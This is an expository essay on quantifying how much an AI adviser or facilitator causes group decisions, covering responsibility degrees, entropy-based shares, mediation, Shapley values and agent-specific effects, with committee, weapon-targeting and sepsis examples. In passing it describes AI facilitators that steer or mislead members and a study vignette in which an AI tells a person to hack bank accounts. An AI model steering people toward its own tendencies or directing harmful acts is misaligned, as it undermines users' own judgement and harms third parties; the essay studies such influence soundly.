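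The score can also change when the modeller describes the AI's behaviour in more detail. Suppose that, instead of one summary, the AI had sent separate private messages to Ana and Ben, and each message changed one vote. If the model has one variable for whether the AI takes part, the AI scores 1. If each message has its own variable, each message scores 1/2, because removing only one leaves plan A ahead by 3 to 2. A modeller could therefore make the AI look less important by dividing its contribution into smaller pieces.

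It is harder to say who made the difference when the AI pre-empts someone. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her.

Dev might have been about to make the summary's argument to the committee himself, and would have persuaded Ana and Ben. If the model leaves out Dev's plan, the AI scores 0, because Ana and Ben would have voted for A anyway. If the model includes the plan, the AI is a cause. It scores 1 if the modeller allows a situation in which the AI provides no summary and Dev still says nothing, or 1/2 if Dev's silence counts as a further change.

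The same problem arises outside voting. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) measures how much one vehicle's movement reduces the safe moves open to another, compared with a default move by the first vehicle. In one simulation, a vehicle moves one space towards another and reduces the other's safe moves from six to five. The first vehicle scores 0.17 if the default is to stay still, but 0 for the same movement if the default is to move forward one space.

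Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it forces people to argue about which model best describes the world. That is reasonable when everyone can see the assumptions, but the statement "the AI had a responsibility of 1" leaves them out. Anyone reporting a score should therefore also state the alternative and the assumed vote without the AI.

### When people might have voted differently anyway

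So far, we have treated how Ana and Ben would have voted without the AI as fixed. But either of them might have voted differently depending on their mood or who spoke last. Halpern puts chance in the background variables rather than the equations, because including it in the equations would make the definitions much more complicated. We can then average the scores over the possible values of those variables.

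Suppose the summary is certain to persuade both Ana and Ben, but each would have had a 30% chance of switching to plan A without it, independently of the other. The chance that neither would have switched is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The chance that exactly one would have is 42%, and the chance that both would have is 9%. If their reasons for switching stay in the background, the AI's scores in these three cases are 1, 1/2 and 0, as in the earlier table. Its average score is

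0.49 × 1 + 0.42 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.70

The chance that the AI changed the decision is 49%, not 70%, because plan B would have won only if neither had switched. The average is higher because the AI also gets half a point when it changed a vote but not the result. Halpern warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities, even though both run from 0 to 1.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin avoid this confusion by measuring how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome. If choosing plan A turns out to be a bad outcome, the summary raised its probability by 49 percentage points, from 51% to 100%.

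The AI's output may also be partly random. Suppose that, given the same discussion, it would have written this summary only half the time, and otherwise a neutral one that changed no votes. Switching the AI on would then have raised plan A's chance of winning from 51% to 75.5%, an increase of 24.5 points, while the summary it actually wrote still raised that chance by 49 points. Someone investigating the summary and someone investigating the decision to use the AI could therefore correctly reach different figures. Both would need evidence from other groups or repeated runs of the AI, because one recorded vote isn't enough to estimate these probabilities.

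## What share of a long run of decisions is the people's own?

A long record of similar decisions can show how likely each result was, which one recorded vote cannot. Suppose a committee decides hundreds of grant applications, and each time an AI first recommends yes or no. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring how well the AI's output predicts the decisions and treating the unpredictable remainder as the human contribution. They designed this measure because the degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), describes one known event, whereas system designers need an average over many future ones. The ResQu share is easy to calculate, but it can be far too low when people and the AI are both good judges, and far too high when people are careless or the AI always gives the same advice.

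### Entropy

The entropy of a decision is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain it is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no decision in which yes has probability *p*,

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is the average surprise of the two answers, weighted by how often each occurs. If the committee approves 90% of applications, a yes carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a no carries 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

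Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once we know another. Suppose the committee approves half of all applications, so each decision has an entropy of 1 bit. The AI also recommends approval half the time, and the committee follows it in 90% of cases. Once we know the recommendation, the recommended decision has a 90% chance, so only 0.47 bits remain. If one recommendation leaves more uncertainty than the other, the conditional entropy is the average of the two amounts, weighted by how often the AI makes each recommendation.

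### Three committees

Douer and Meyer divide the uncertainty that remains by the uncertainty at the start:

ResQu share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is the AI's output, H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome and H(Z|Y) is its conditional entropy given the output. The share ranges from 0, when the AI's output completely determines the outcome, to 1, when knowing the output does not help predict the outcome.

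The committee that follows the AI 90% of the time scores 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47. It departed from the AI in only 10 of every 100 cases, so the score doesn't mean it decided 47 of them for itself.

A second committee tosses a coin for each application. Knowing the AI's recommendation doesn't help predict how the coin will land, so the full bit of uncertainty remains and the committee scores 1.

A third committee never sees the AI's recommendations. The committee and the AI are each right in 95% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree in 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). The entropy of a 90.5–9.5 split is about 0.45 bits. This committee therefore scores slightly lower than the one that usually obeys the AI, although the AI had no effect on its decisions.

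The third committee's score is low because the formula cannot distinguish obedience from the natural agreement of two good judges. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "overlap" for the fraction of an AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. The formula makes the opposite error with the coin-tossing committee, which gets a perfect score without reading any applications because noise counts as a human contribution.

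### Shuffling the recommendations

Randomising the AI's output removes the first problem, which arises because the merits of each application influence both the third committee and its AI. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) shows that a common cause like this can make one variable predict another even if neither affects the other. Without a common cause, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other is a reasonable measure of causal strength.

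To illustrate how to break such a link, they imagine a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. The same number of doses then goes to people chosen at random, so age no longer affects who gets one. The equivalent for a committee is to shuffle the AI's recommendations among the applications. The committee receives as many yeses and noes as before, but these are now unrelated to merit.

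| Committee | Share in the ordinary record | Share with shuffled recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI 90% of the time, whatever the case | 47% | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 100% |
| Never sees the AI | 45% | 100% |

Shuffled advice is wrong half the time in this example, and a committee that noticed would stop following it. The committee's share would then be higher than in normal use. Testers could instead shuffle only a small random selection of cases and calculate the share from those alone. They should use practice applications, because a real applicant could lose a grant because of a recommendation meant for someone else.

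The coin-tossers still score 100%. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure that gives no credit for coin tosses, because they add no useful information. It estimates how much more accurate an ideal decision-maker could be with both the AI's predictions and people's decisions than with the predictions alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time and unaided people are right 95% of the time, people's decisions can raise the best possible accuracy by 5 points.

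Guo and colleagues applied the same approach to a study in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. Decisions that people made with the AI's help contained about 30%, so people gained from the AI but did not use much of its information. The measure requires a right answer, so it cannot be used when a committee must choose between plans that serve different values.

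### An AI that always gives the same advice

Shuffling the AI's recommendations cannot help if it recommends approval every time, because every ordering is the same. Knowing its recommendation then removes no uncertainty about the decisions, so the committee scores 100% even if the AI has raised the approval rate from 50% to 90%.

The problem also arises in milder forms. Suppose the AI recommends approval in 95% of cases, and the committee still follows it 90% of the time whatever it recommends. The committee now approves 86% of applications. Its decisions have an entropy of 0.58 bits, of which 0.47 bits remain once we know the AI's recommendation. The committee's share is therefore 80%, up from 47% when the AI's recommendations were evenly divided, even though it follows the AI just as often.

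*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) discusses correcting this by calculating the influence as if every possible input were equally common, which would bring the share back to 47%. But testers would need to know how the committee responds when the AI recommends rejection, and this AI rarely recommends it. Janzing and colleagues prefer to use the inputs that actually occur, partly because estimates based on rare ones are unreliable. A simpler safeguard is to compare the committee's decisions with those of similar committees without the AI, which would reveal the rise from 50% to 90%.

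### The final word, but a small share

Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator sees the classification, has some separate information about the object and decides whether to attack. The operator can overrule the system every time.

The model describes each judge by its detection sensitivity, the distance between its average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often is right 69% of the time if its sensitivity is 1, and about 87% of the time if it is 2.3. The model assumes that the operator knows how good the system is, combines both sources of information perfectly and cares about errors as much as the system's designers do. In the main example, one object in five is a target.

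| System's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

A small share here results from good judgement, because an operator whose adviser is much better than they are should usually follow its advice. Insisting on contributing more would lead the operator to attack more of the wrong objects. We therefore cannot tell from the share whether the operator was careless or sensibly deferred to the system.

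The share is also the same whether the system waits for the operator's approval or attacks unless the operator stops it. Baum and Laux call these a gate and a switch, and they are identical in the model because the operator has the same information and options in both. But real operators may be tired, distracted or slow, and then it matters a great deal what happens if they do nothing.

People should rely less on a superior system if it serves different priorities. Suppose a system is three times as sensitive as its operator, but its designers care far more about avoiding missed targets, while the operator cares more about sparing bystanders. If their thresholds for attacking differ more than tenfold, the operator's share rises from below 10% to between 40% and 50%. A committee may likewise have good reason to overrule a better-informed AI that serves different priorities.

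People's share can be zero in an ordinary workplace. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory where an operator presses a button to flush a milk tank with detergent when a sensor alerts them that the tank is empty. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk.

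Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. But only about one alert in 4,000 is false, so even when the operator thinks the tank is full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and checking an empty one wastes about 750. When the operator doubts an alert, the expected loss is about 11 shekels from flushing and 748 from checking. The best policy is to flush after every alert, so the sensor determines everything the operator does, and the operator's own share of the decisions is zero. This figure assumes an ideal operator, and the researchers did not calculate it from records of what the factory's operators did.

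### Predicted and measured shares

Real people don't combine information perfectly, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors who used the height of a rectangle on a screen to decide whether an item was intact or defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The researchers made the task easier or harder by changing how much the heights of intact and defective items overlapped.

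Each student judged 100 items with a weak system (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (2.3). The first 50 with each were mainly for practice. The students were also weak or strong judges, with the same two sensitivities, depending on their version of the task.

| Students | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
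| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The second experiment gave 30 weak judges two strong systems. One had the same priorities as the students, and the other was so strongly biased toward catching defects that it also rejected 65% of intact items. The model predicted shares of 12% and 73%, respectively, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%.

Predicted and measured shares rose and fell together across the six conditions (correlation 0.98), and students' ratings of their own contribution followed a similar pattern. But in both experiments, the measured share for weak judges with a strong system that shared their priorities was more than 30 points higher than predicted. The model is therefore better at ranking systems than at predicting how much people will contribute to any one of them.

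The weak judges' extra share came from mistakes. With the strong system in the first experiment, they and the system had a combined sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. A manager who saw only the shares might think these students were exercising more independent judgement than the model predicted, when they were making the decisions worse.

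Overlap also lowers the measured share of strong judges who have a strong system. If these students had never looked at the light and had judged the rectangles as well as possible, they would still have agreed with the system about 77% of the time, because both were usually right. Their share by the ResQu formula would have been about 78%, so their measured share of 60% is closer to complete independence than it appears.

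### When behaviour changes

The calculation assumes that people and the AI behave in a stable way and that we know the probabilities. Suppose a committee ignores the AI and decides by coin toss for a year, then follows the AI in every decision for a year. The committee's share is 100% in the first year and 0% in the second. If we pool the two years, the committee agrees with the AI 75% of the time and its share is 81%, which describes neither year. Douer and Meyer recommend limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it to see whether the result settles.

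But shorter periods contain fewer decisions, which makes the estimate less precise. If a committee follows the AI in 18 of 20 cases, its estimated share is 47%. But its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, which means a share anywhere from about 90% down to 10%. With 180 agreements in 200 cases, the plausible range for the share narrows to about 34% to 61%. A board that makes one comparable decision a month would need more than 16 years to reach 200 cases.

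Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to decisions in which conditions change over time. In their model, automation has a major influence only if it is highly sensitive and the person is not, because a highly sensitive person is unlikely to abandon an initial position. Fatigue can therefore make the human contribution fall suddenly, which they call a "Responsibility Cliff". An average over a whole shift could hide hours in which the operator contributed almost nothing.

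### A single past event

Entropy isn't useful after a single accident, because the probabilities can't be estimated from one event. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore propose two other measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

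In their example, 20% of cases are real problems. A warning system flags a case, which by itself would imply a 72% chance of a problem. But the person has seen strong evidence that nothing is wrong, which by itself would imply a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person ignores the warning, and there turns out to be a problem.

Douer and Meyer find the person's share of the information by measuring how far the combined estimate is from each separate estimate. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's and 0.16 from the person's, so the person's share is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. This is what an ideal person would have taken from the evidence, but someone who dismissed the warning without looking at it would get the same score.

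The second measure compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best choice:

reasonableness = *e*^(value of the choice − value of the best choice)

Ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points, and acting on it had an expected value of −8.4. Ignoring it was therefore the best choice and scores 1, despite the bad result. Acting on the warning would have scored almost 0, but that score depends on the units. If each unit were ten times as large, the gap between the choices would shrink from 16 to 1.6, and acting on the warning would score 0.20. The measure can reliably identify the best choice, but it can show how unreasonable another choice was only if everyone first agrees on a scale.

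### When the outcome is a text

A group that writes a statement will probably never produce the same one twice, so we cannot estimate probabilities by counting how often each text occurs. One solution is to sort the texts into categories, but the members' share then depends on which categories we choose. Suppose the AI determines whether each statement supports plan A or plan B, while the members determine whether it demands an independent review. If we record only the plan, the members' share is 0%. If we also record whether the statement demands a review, and all four combinations are equally common, the members account for one of the outcome's two bits of entropy, so their share is 50%.

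Another solution is to estimate the probabilities with a language model, as Xie and colleagues do. But their measure of the human contribution is the part of the outcome that the human input explains, whereas the ResQu share is the part that the AI's output leaves unexplained. Guo and colleagues' approach can also handle text if there is a right answer. They trained a statistical model to predict blood-test results from radiologists' written reports and from AI readings of the same chest X-rays. Each source added useful information to the other.

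### When several people decide

The ResQu formula treats everyone except the AI as one person. To find Ana's own share in a committee of five, we could measure how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know the other four votes. If all five members vote by coin toss, her share is 37.5%, the same as her chance of being pivotal. The five members' shares add up to 187.5%, so they are not portions of a whole.

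If Ana and Ben always vote the same way, anyone who knows one's vote also knows the other's, so each has a share of 0. But as a pair they have a share of 75%, the chance that their joint vote is decisive. An investigator who checked only individuals would conclude that neither mattered.

People and an AI can also depend on each other in ways that separate shares do not capture. Suppose a committee follows the AI's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of its cases and does the opposite in the rest. A different recommendation would have reversed every decision, but knowing the recommendation alone does not help predict the decision, so the committee's share is 100%. Janzing and colleagues use the same logical structure to show that a cause's effect can be undetectable when the cause is examined alone. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI in mathematical research,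 gives a more constructive example, in which a person may reformulate a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result that the person then needs to finish the proof. The paper argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless its users specify what they are measuring.

The ResQu share has a further problem with an AI facilitator, whose output can depend on what the members say. Suppose one facilitator always reports accurately which plan most members favour, and the committee always adopts that plan. The report predicts every decision, so the members' share is 0, even though their opinions determine the result. A second facilitator recommends plan A at every meeting, whatever the members think, and they adopt it 90% of the time. Its output never varies, so the members' share is 100%. The ResQu share is therefore higher with the facilitator that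 ignores the members' opinions, when it should be lower.

One remedy is to let Y be which facilitator a group has, and to assign facilitators at random. Suppose plan A wins 50% of the time with the accurate facilitator and 90% of the time with the one that always recommends it. If each facilitator runs the same number of meetings, the result has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and 0.73 bits remain once we know which facilitator the group had. The choice of facilitator therefore accounts for about 17% of the uncertainty. The other 83% includes the members' influence, chance, and any random variation in what each AI writes. To separate these, testers would have to vary the members' opinions as well.

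## Can an effect that passes through both people and AI be divided between them?

An AI facilitator without a vote changes decisions mainly by changing what people do, so its effect and theirs overlap. Researchers can divide this effect by route, for example into a part that passes through members' votes and a part that does not. But the part that passes through votes depends on both the AI's messages and the members' responses, so any percentage split between the AI and the members depends on a rule that someone has chosen.

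### Direct and mediated effects

Suppose researchers randomly assign different kinds of help to many committees that must choose between plans A and B. Members can attach conditions to their votes, so whoever drafts the final text sometimes has to decide which plan the committee backed. Without AI, 30% of committees choose plan A. With an AI that both facilitates the discussion and drafts the text, 55% do. When the AI only drafts, and members vote as they would have without AI, 35% do.

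The total effect of the AI is 55 − 30 = 25 points. The direct effect, which is what the AI adds when the votes stay as they would have been without it, is 35 − 30 = 5 points. The mediated effect, which passes through changed votes, is 55 − 35 = 20 points. By this calculation, 80% of the total effect passes through people.

However, the split depends on which change we make first. Suppose 45% of committees choose plan A when the AI facilitates but a person drafts the text.

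| | Unaided discussion and votes | AI-facilitated discussion and votes |
|---|---|---|
| A person drafts the text | 30% | 45% |
| The AI drafts the text | 35% | 55% |

If we change the votes first, they account for 15 points and the drafting for 10, so only 60% of the effect passes through people. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the AI's drafting has a larger effect once its facilitation has changed the votes. Changing the votes first counts that extra effect as part of the drafting's share, while changing the drafting first counts it as part of the votes' share.

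This example is unusually convenient because researchers can switch facilitation and drafting on and off separately. Most studies instead measure an intermediate factor, estimate the AI's effect on that factor and the factor's effect on the outcome, and multiply the two. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) did this for online advertisements that people made with AI. Working with AI raised the click rate by about 1% through better text, but had no detectable effect on clicks overall. A mediated effect can therefore exist even when the total effect is close to zero.

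Percentages from such studies can be unstable. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer. In its satellite study, 44% of the effect passed through the intermediate variable when compared with a vignette, and 82% when compared with a placebo. In its science study, the mediated effect against a placebo was 0.33 and the direct effect was −0.23. The total was 0.10, so the mediated "share" would be over 300%.

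These calculations also assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that document length accounts for about a third of a fall in quality scores (95% confidence interval 18% to 53%), but warns that this assumption may not hold. It could easily fail in a committee, because members who already lean towards plan A may both vote for it and word their conditions in its favour. Randomly assigning the AI does not solve this, because it does not make their votes random.

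We can also divide an effect by time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of advice into what happens when someone first receives it and what changes as they get used to it. If advice raises accuracy by 8 points at first and habituation then lowers it by 6, the effect after long use is 2 points. They assume that advice affects outcomes only through the person's decision, which would be wrong for an AI that also drafts the text. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

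*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* instead treats the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information the AI adds, minus a penalty for people's imperfect use of it. A small benefit could therefore come from an uninformative AI or from people who misuse an informative one.

### The AI, or the people it persuaded?

In the first calculation, 20 points pass through votes that members cast freely. The argument for crediting these points to the AI is that the committees were alike on average except for the AI's involvement. If persuasion never counted as the AI's effect, an AI facilitator that only ran discussions would be counted as having no effect on decisions, however many votes it changed.

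One argument for crediting the people is that they could have listened to the AI and still voted the other way. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that people tend to pick out free and deliberate human actions as causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found a similar pattern in its hacking experiments. The AI's causal rating was 57 out of 100 when it told a person to hack bank accounts, but about 25 when it told the person only to raise money and hacking was the person's idea. In the second case, the person's rating was 92. But an AI facilitator may have argued for the plan that the committee chose, so its role can be closer to that of the AI that told the person to hack.

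People may also judge humans and AIs by different standards. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg asked 50 people to rate how responsible a human driver and an AI driving assistant were in 16 simulated journeys that failed to arrive on time. Average ratings of the human closely followed a model based on what would have happened if the human had made a different choice about who should drive, and on how expected that choice was (correlation 0.83). Ratings of the AI followed how long it had driven (correlation 0.96), although they varied little between journeys. If people judge AI facilitators the same way, they may base an AI's responsibility on how much it said rather than on whether it changed the result.

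Both arguments are correct about the same 20 points. The votes would not have changed without the AI, or if the members had rejected what it told them. Causation therefore gives no reason to assign the points to only the AI or only the members.

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that tracing an AI's influence cannot settle who should answer for a judgement. For example, a peer reviewer can adopt a criticism that an AI wrote if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. Ana would have voted for plan B without the AI. By Ye's test, she still owns the judgement behind her vote for plan A if she can explain why that plan is better, and otherwise nobody does.

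### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Suppose a proposal passes only if the AI lists it and the committee approves it, and both happen. The proposal would have failed if either step had been missing, so each accounts for 100% of the result, and the shares add up to 200%. The total can correctly exceed 100% because each share measures how much of the result would disappear without one contributor, and removing either contributor can eliminate the same part of the result.

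*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to train teams of AI models, comparing the team's reward with what the team would have earned without one member. It doesn't do this for the model that writes the final answer, because without that model there would be no answer to score. Removing a whole committee causes the same problem, since there would be no decision to compare.

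The Shapley value, which also underlies the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power, gives shares that add up to the whole effect. It credits each contributor with the change that occurs when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Here nothing passes until both the AI and the committee have joined, so whichever joins second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each half.

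The same method gives a single answer for the table of four percentages. Changed votes account for 15 or 20 points, depending on the order, which averages to 17.5. Drafting accounts for the other 7.5. We could also treat persuasion like the listed proposal, because a vote changes only if the AI makes its case and the member accepts it. Splitting the 17.5 points equally would then give 8.75 to the members and 8.75 to the AI. With the 7.5 points from drafting, the AI's share would be 16.25 points, or 65% of the total effect.

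The 65% figure depends heavily on convention. The method requires the shares to add up to the total and gives every order equal weight. In reality, the AI always lists the proposal before the committee votes, and counting only that order would give the committee all the credit.

We also have to choose who counts as a contributor and what would happen without each one. *MACIE* (2025) applies the Shapley value to teams of software agents, and agents that have not yet joined follow a "baseline policy". For a facilitator, the baseline might be no list, or a list that a human secretary would have written. The table shows how these choices change the division of credit for the proposal.

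| Setup | AI's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| One AI and one committee | 50% | 50% |
| Five separate members, three of whom must approve | 50% | 50% (10% each) |
| Five separate members, all of whom must approve | 17% | 83% (17% each) |
| One AI finds the proposal, another lists it, and one committee approves it | 67% | 33% |
| One AI and one committee, but a secretary would have listed the proposal half the time | 25% | 75% |

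Everyday judgements of causation are sensitive to similar choices. In one of the hacking experiments, a person asked an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack bank accounts. The person did the same thing in both versions of the story, but their average causal rating was 51 when the AI was described as a single system and 25 when it was described as a language model directing a separate tool.

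Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object to using the Shapley value to assign blame because whoever contributes more to a task may receive more of the blame. A facilitator that did most of the preparation for a decision could get most of the blame when the decision turned out badly, even if the preparation was careful.

Some percentages add up only because the method divides a fixed total. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 real conversations in which people worked with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. A language model broke each task into specific requirements and judged which messages had influenced each one. It also counted indirect influence, such as when a chatbot's draft prompted the user to ask for something new.

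By this measure, the chatbots contributed 11% to 26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task. They contributed more to the details, including 47% of specific requirements in data analysis. In a study of 10 users, seeing such an analysis shifted their ratings of their own and the AI's contributions by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. But the researchers did not test what users would have asked for without the chatbots' messages, so the scores don't measure how much difference those messages made. They only show which messages a model rated as influential.

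### One agent's effect through another

In a long discussion, the AI and the members respond to each other many times, so an effect can take too many routes to list. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) group the routes by agent, meaning any person or AI system that acts. They ask how much of the effect of one agent's action passes through another agent's later actions.

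Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but would probably have lived if it had recommended treatment E. Treatment E may be better, or recommending it may simply have prompted the clinician to step in. To find the part that passes through the clinician, we compare three versions of events:

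1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds naturally. We record what the clinician does.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. We record what the AI does in later rounds.
3. The AI does exactly what it did in version 2, but the clinician does what they did in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in version 3 minus the chance in version 2. The AI takes the same actions in both versions, so any difference must come from the clinician's actions.

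The researchers tested the measure in simulations where software played the clinician, the AI and the patient. They trained the AI on slightly wrong information about how well some drugs work, which gave the clinician grounds to override it. They then looked at treatments that failed and collected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each have had at least an 80% chance of preventing the failure.

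The more the simulated clinician trusted the AI, the less of the AI's effect passed through the clinician. Even at a fairly high level of trust, the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions. In those cases, a different recommendation would have helped largely because the clinician would have acted differently. The analysis covered only failures that one different action would probably have prevented, so the 40% does not describe ordinary treatment.

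When the clinician trusted the AI completely, the clinician-specific effect fell to zero. This result depends on what the simulation counts as an action, although zero seems a sensible score for someone who approves everything. A clinician who agrees with the AI does nothing, and the AI's treatment goes ahead. In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is a switch. If patients received only treatments the clinician ordered, the clinician would be a gate, and ordering E instead of C would count as the clinician's own action. The AI's entire effect would then pass through the clinician, even if the clinician were just as obedient.

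A committee decides by its members' votes, so a facilitator's effect on the decision can pass entirely through those votes even if members cast them without thinking. A large mediated effect is therefore not evidence that people exercised judgement.

### Dividing the effect of one action

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues divide the total effect of an action in one case. In their example, a simulated clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

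To divide these 82 points, the researchers first left the treatment at step 10 unchanged but changed everyone's later actions to what they would have been after vasopressors. This alone gave a 37.4% chance of success. Changing the treatment as well added the other 44.6 points, which passed through the patient's condition. About 46% of the effect therefore passed through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 54% through the patient. The parts add up because the researchers measured the patient's part after changing the later actions. Likewise, in the committee example, the 15 points for votes add up to 25 only when drafting is counted as 10 points rather than 5.

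Dividing the 37.4 points between the clinician and the AI raises the problem of shares again, because their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in similar simulations, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value to split the joint effect. H. P. Young's 1985 theorem implies that only this method meets their four conditions, which include adding up to the total and giving equal contributors equal shares. This justifies the split only for someone who accepts all four conditions.

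They also suggest using the result to assign blame. We might expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10, because the other 26.5% of its effect ran through the AI's later recommendations. That figure depends on both the Shapley value and a judgement about what the clinician should have foreseen.

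In another of their simulations, which is closer to AI facilitation, a language model told two software couriers which objects to collect and deliver. Changing its instruction to one courier had the same total effect on the team's reward as making the courier disobey and collect the other object. But changing the instruction affected the reward only through the courier's actions, because the language model could not move anything itself. The effect of a facilitator that only runs the discussion is likewise always 100% mediated, whether it informs the members or misleads them.

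### Single cases and luck

Random assignment is enough to estimate the 25-point average effect, but not to work out what one committee would have done without the AI. Suppose a committee had the AI and chose plan A. If the AI never turns a committee away from plan A, then of every 55 committees that choose A with the AI, 30 would have chosen it anyway and 25 would have chosen plan B. The chance that the AI changed this committee's decision is therefore 25/55, or about 45%.

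But the AI might push some committees towards plan A and others away from it. In the extreme case, all 55 in every hundred that chose plan A with the AI would have chosen plan B without it, while the 30 that would have chosen plan A without the AI switched to plan B. The percentages choosing plan A with and without the AI would be unchanged, but the chance that the AI changed this committee's decision would be 100%.

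Triantafyllou and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption called noise monotonicity. They represent everything unpredictable about a variable as one hidden number, which we can think of as luck, and put the variable's possible values in order. They then assume that more luck never produces a lower value, whatever the circumstances. For a choice between two plans, this implies that the AI can push committees in only one direction. They prove that if the luck behind each variable is also independent, observed behaviour is enough to calculate an agent-specific effect in a particular case. Without such an assumption, even experiments generally can't identify these effects once agents respond to each other over several rounds.

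Researchers cannot tell from observed behaviour whether noise monotonicity holds, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce any pattern of observed probabilities. The assumption also requires ordering values that may have no natural order, such as eight possible treatments. In a simpler simulation with known answers, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. When the researchers repeated the sepsis analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders, the clinician-specific effect still fell as trust rose. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on one particular set of orders, but all these analyses relied on noise monotonicity.

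Where the assumption is doubtful, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating bounds instead of a single figure. For the committee that chose plan A, the bounds on the chance that the AI changed its decision would be 45% and 100%.

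## When does an AI's influence help a group decide for itself, and when does it steer?

An AI can change a committee's decision and still increase the members' influence, as the imaginary facilitator X did by drawing out facts the members hadn't shared. An AI helps a group decide for itself when it makes the decision depend more on what the members think and know, and steers the group when it makes the decision depend more on its own tendencies, which vary with the model and the prompt.

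### Three meetings that look alike

Suppose only one committee member, Carla, knows that the supplier for plan A is close to bankruptcy. When the committee meets without an AI, she never mentions it, and plan A wins. Plan A would also have won if the supplier had been financially sound, so her knowledge has no effect on the outcome.

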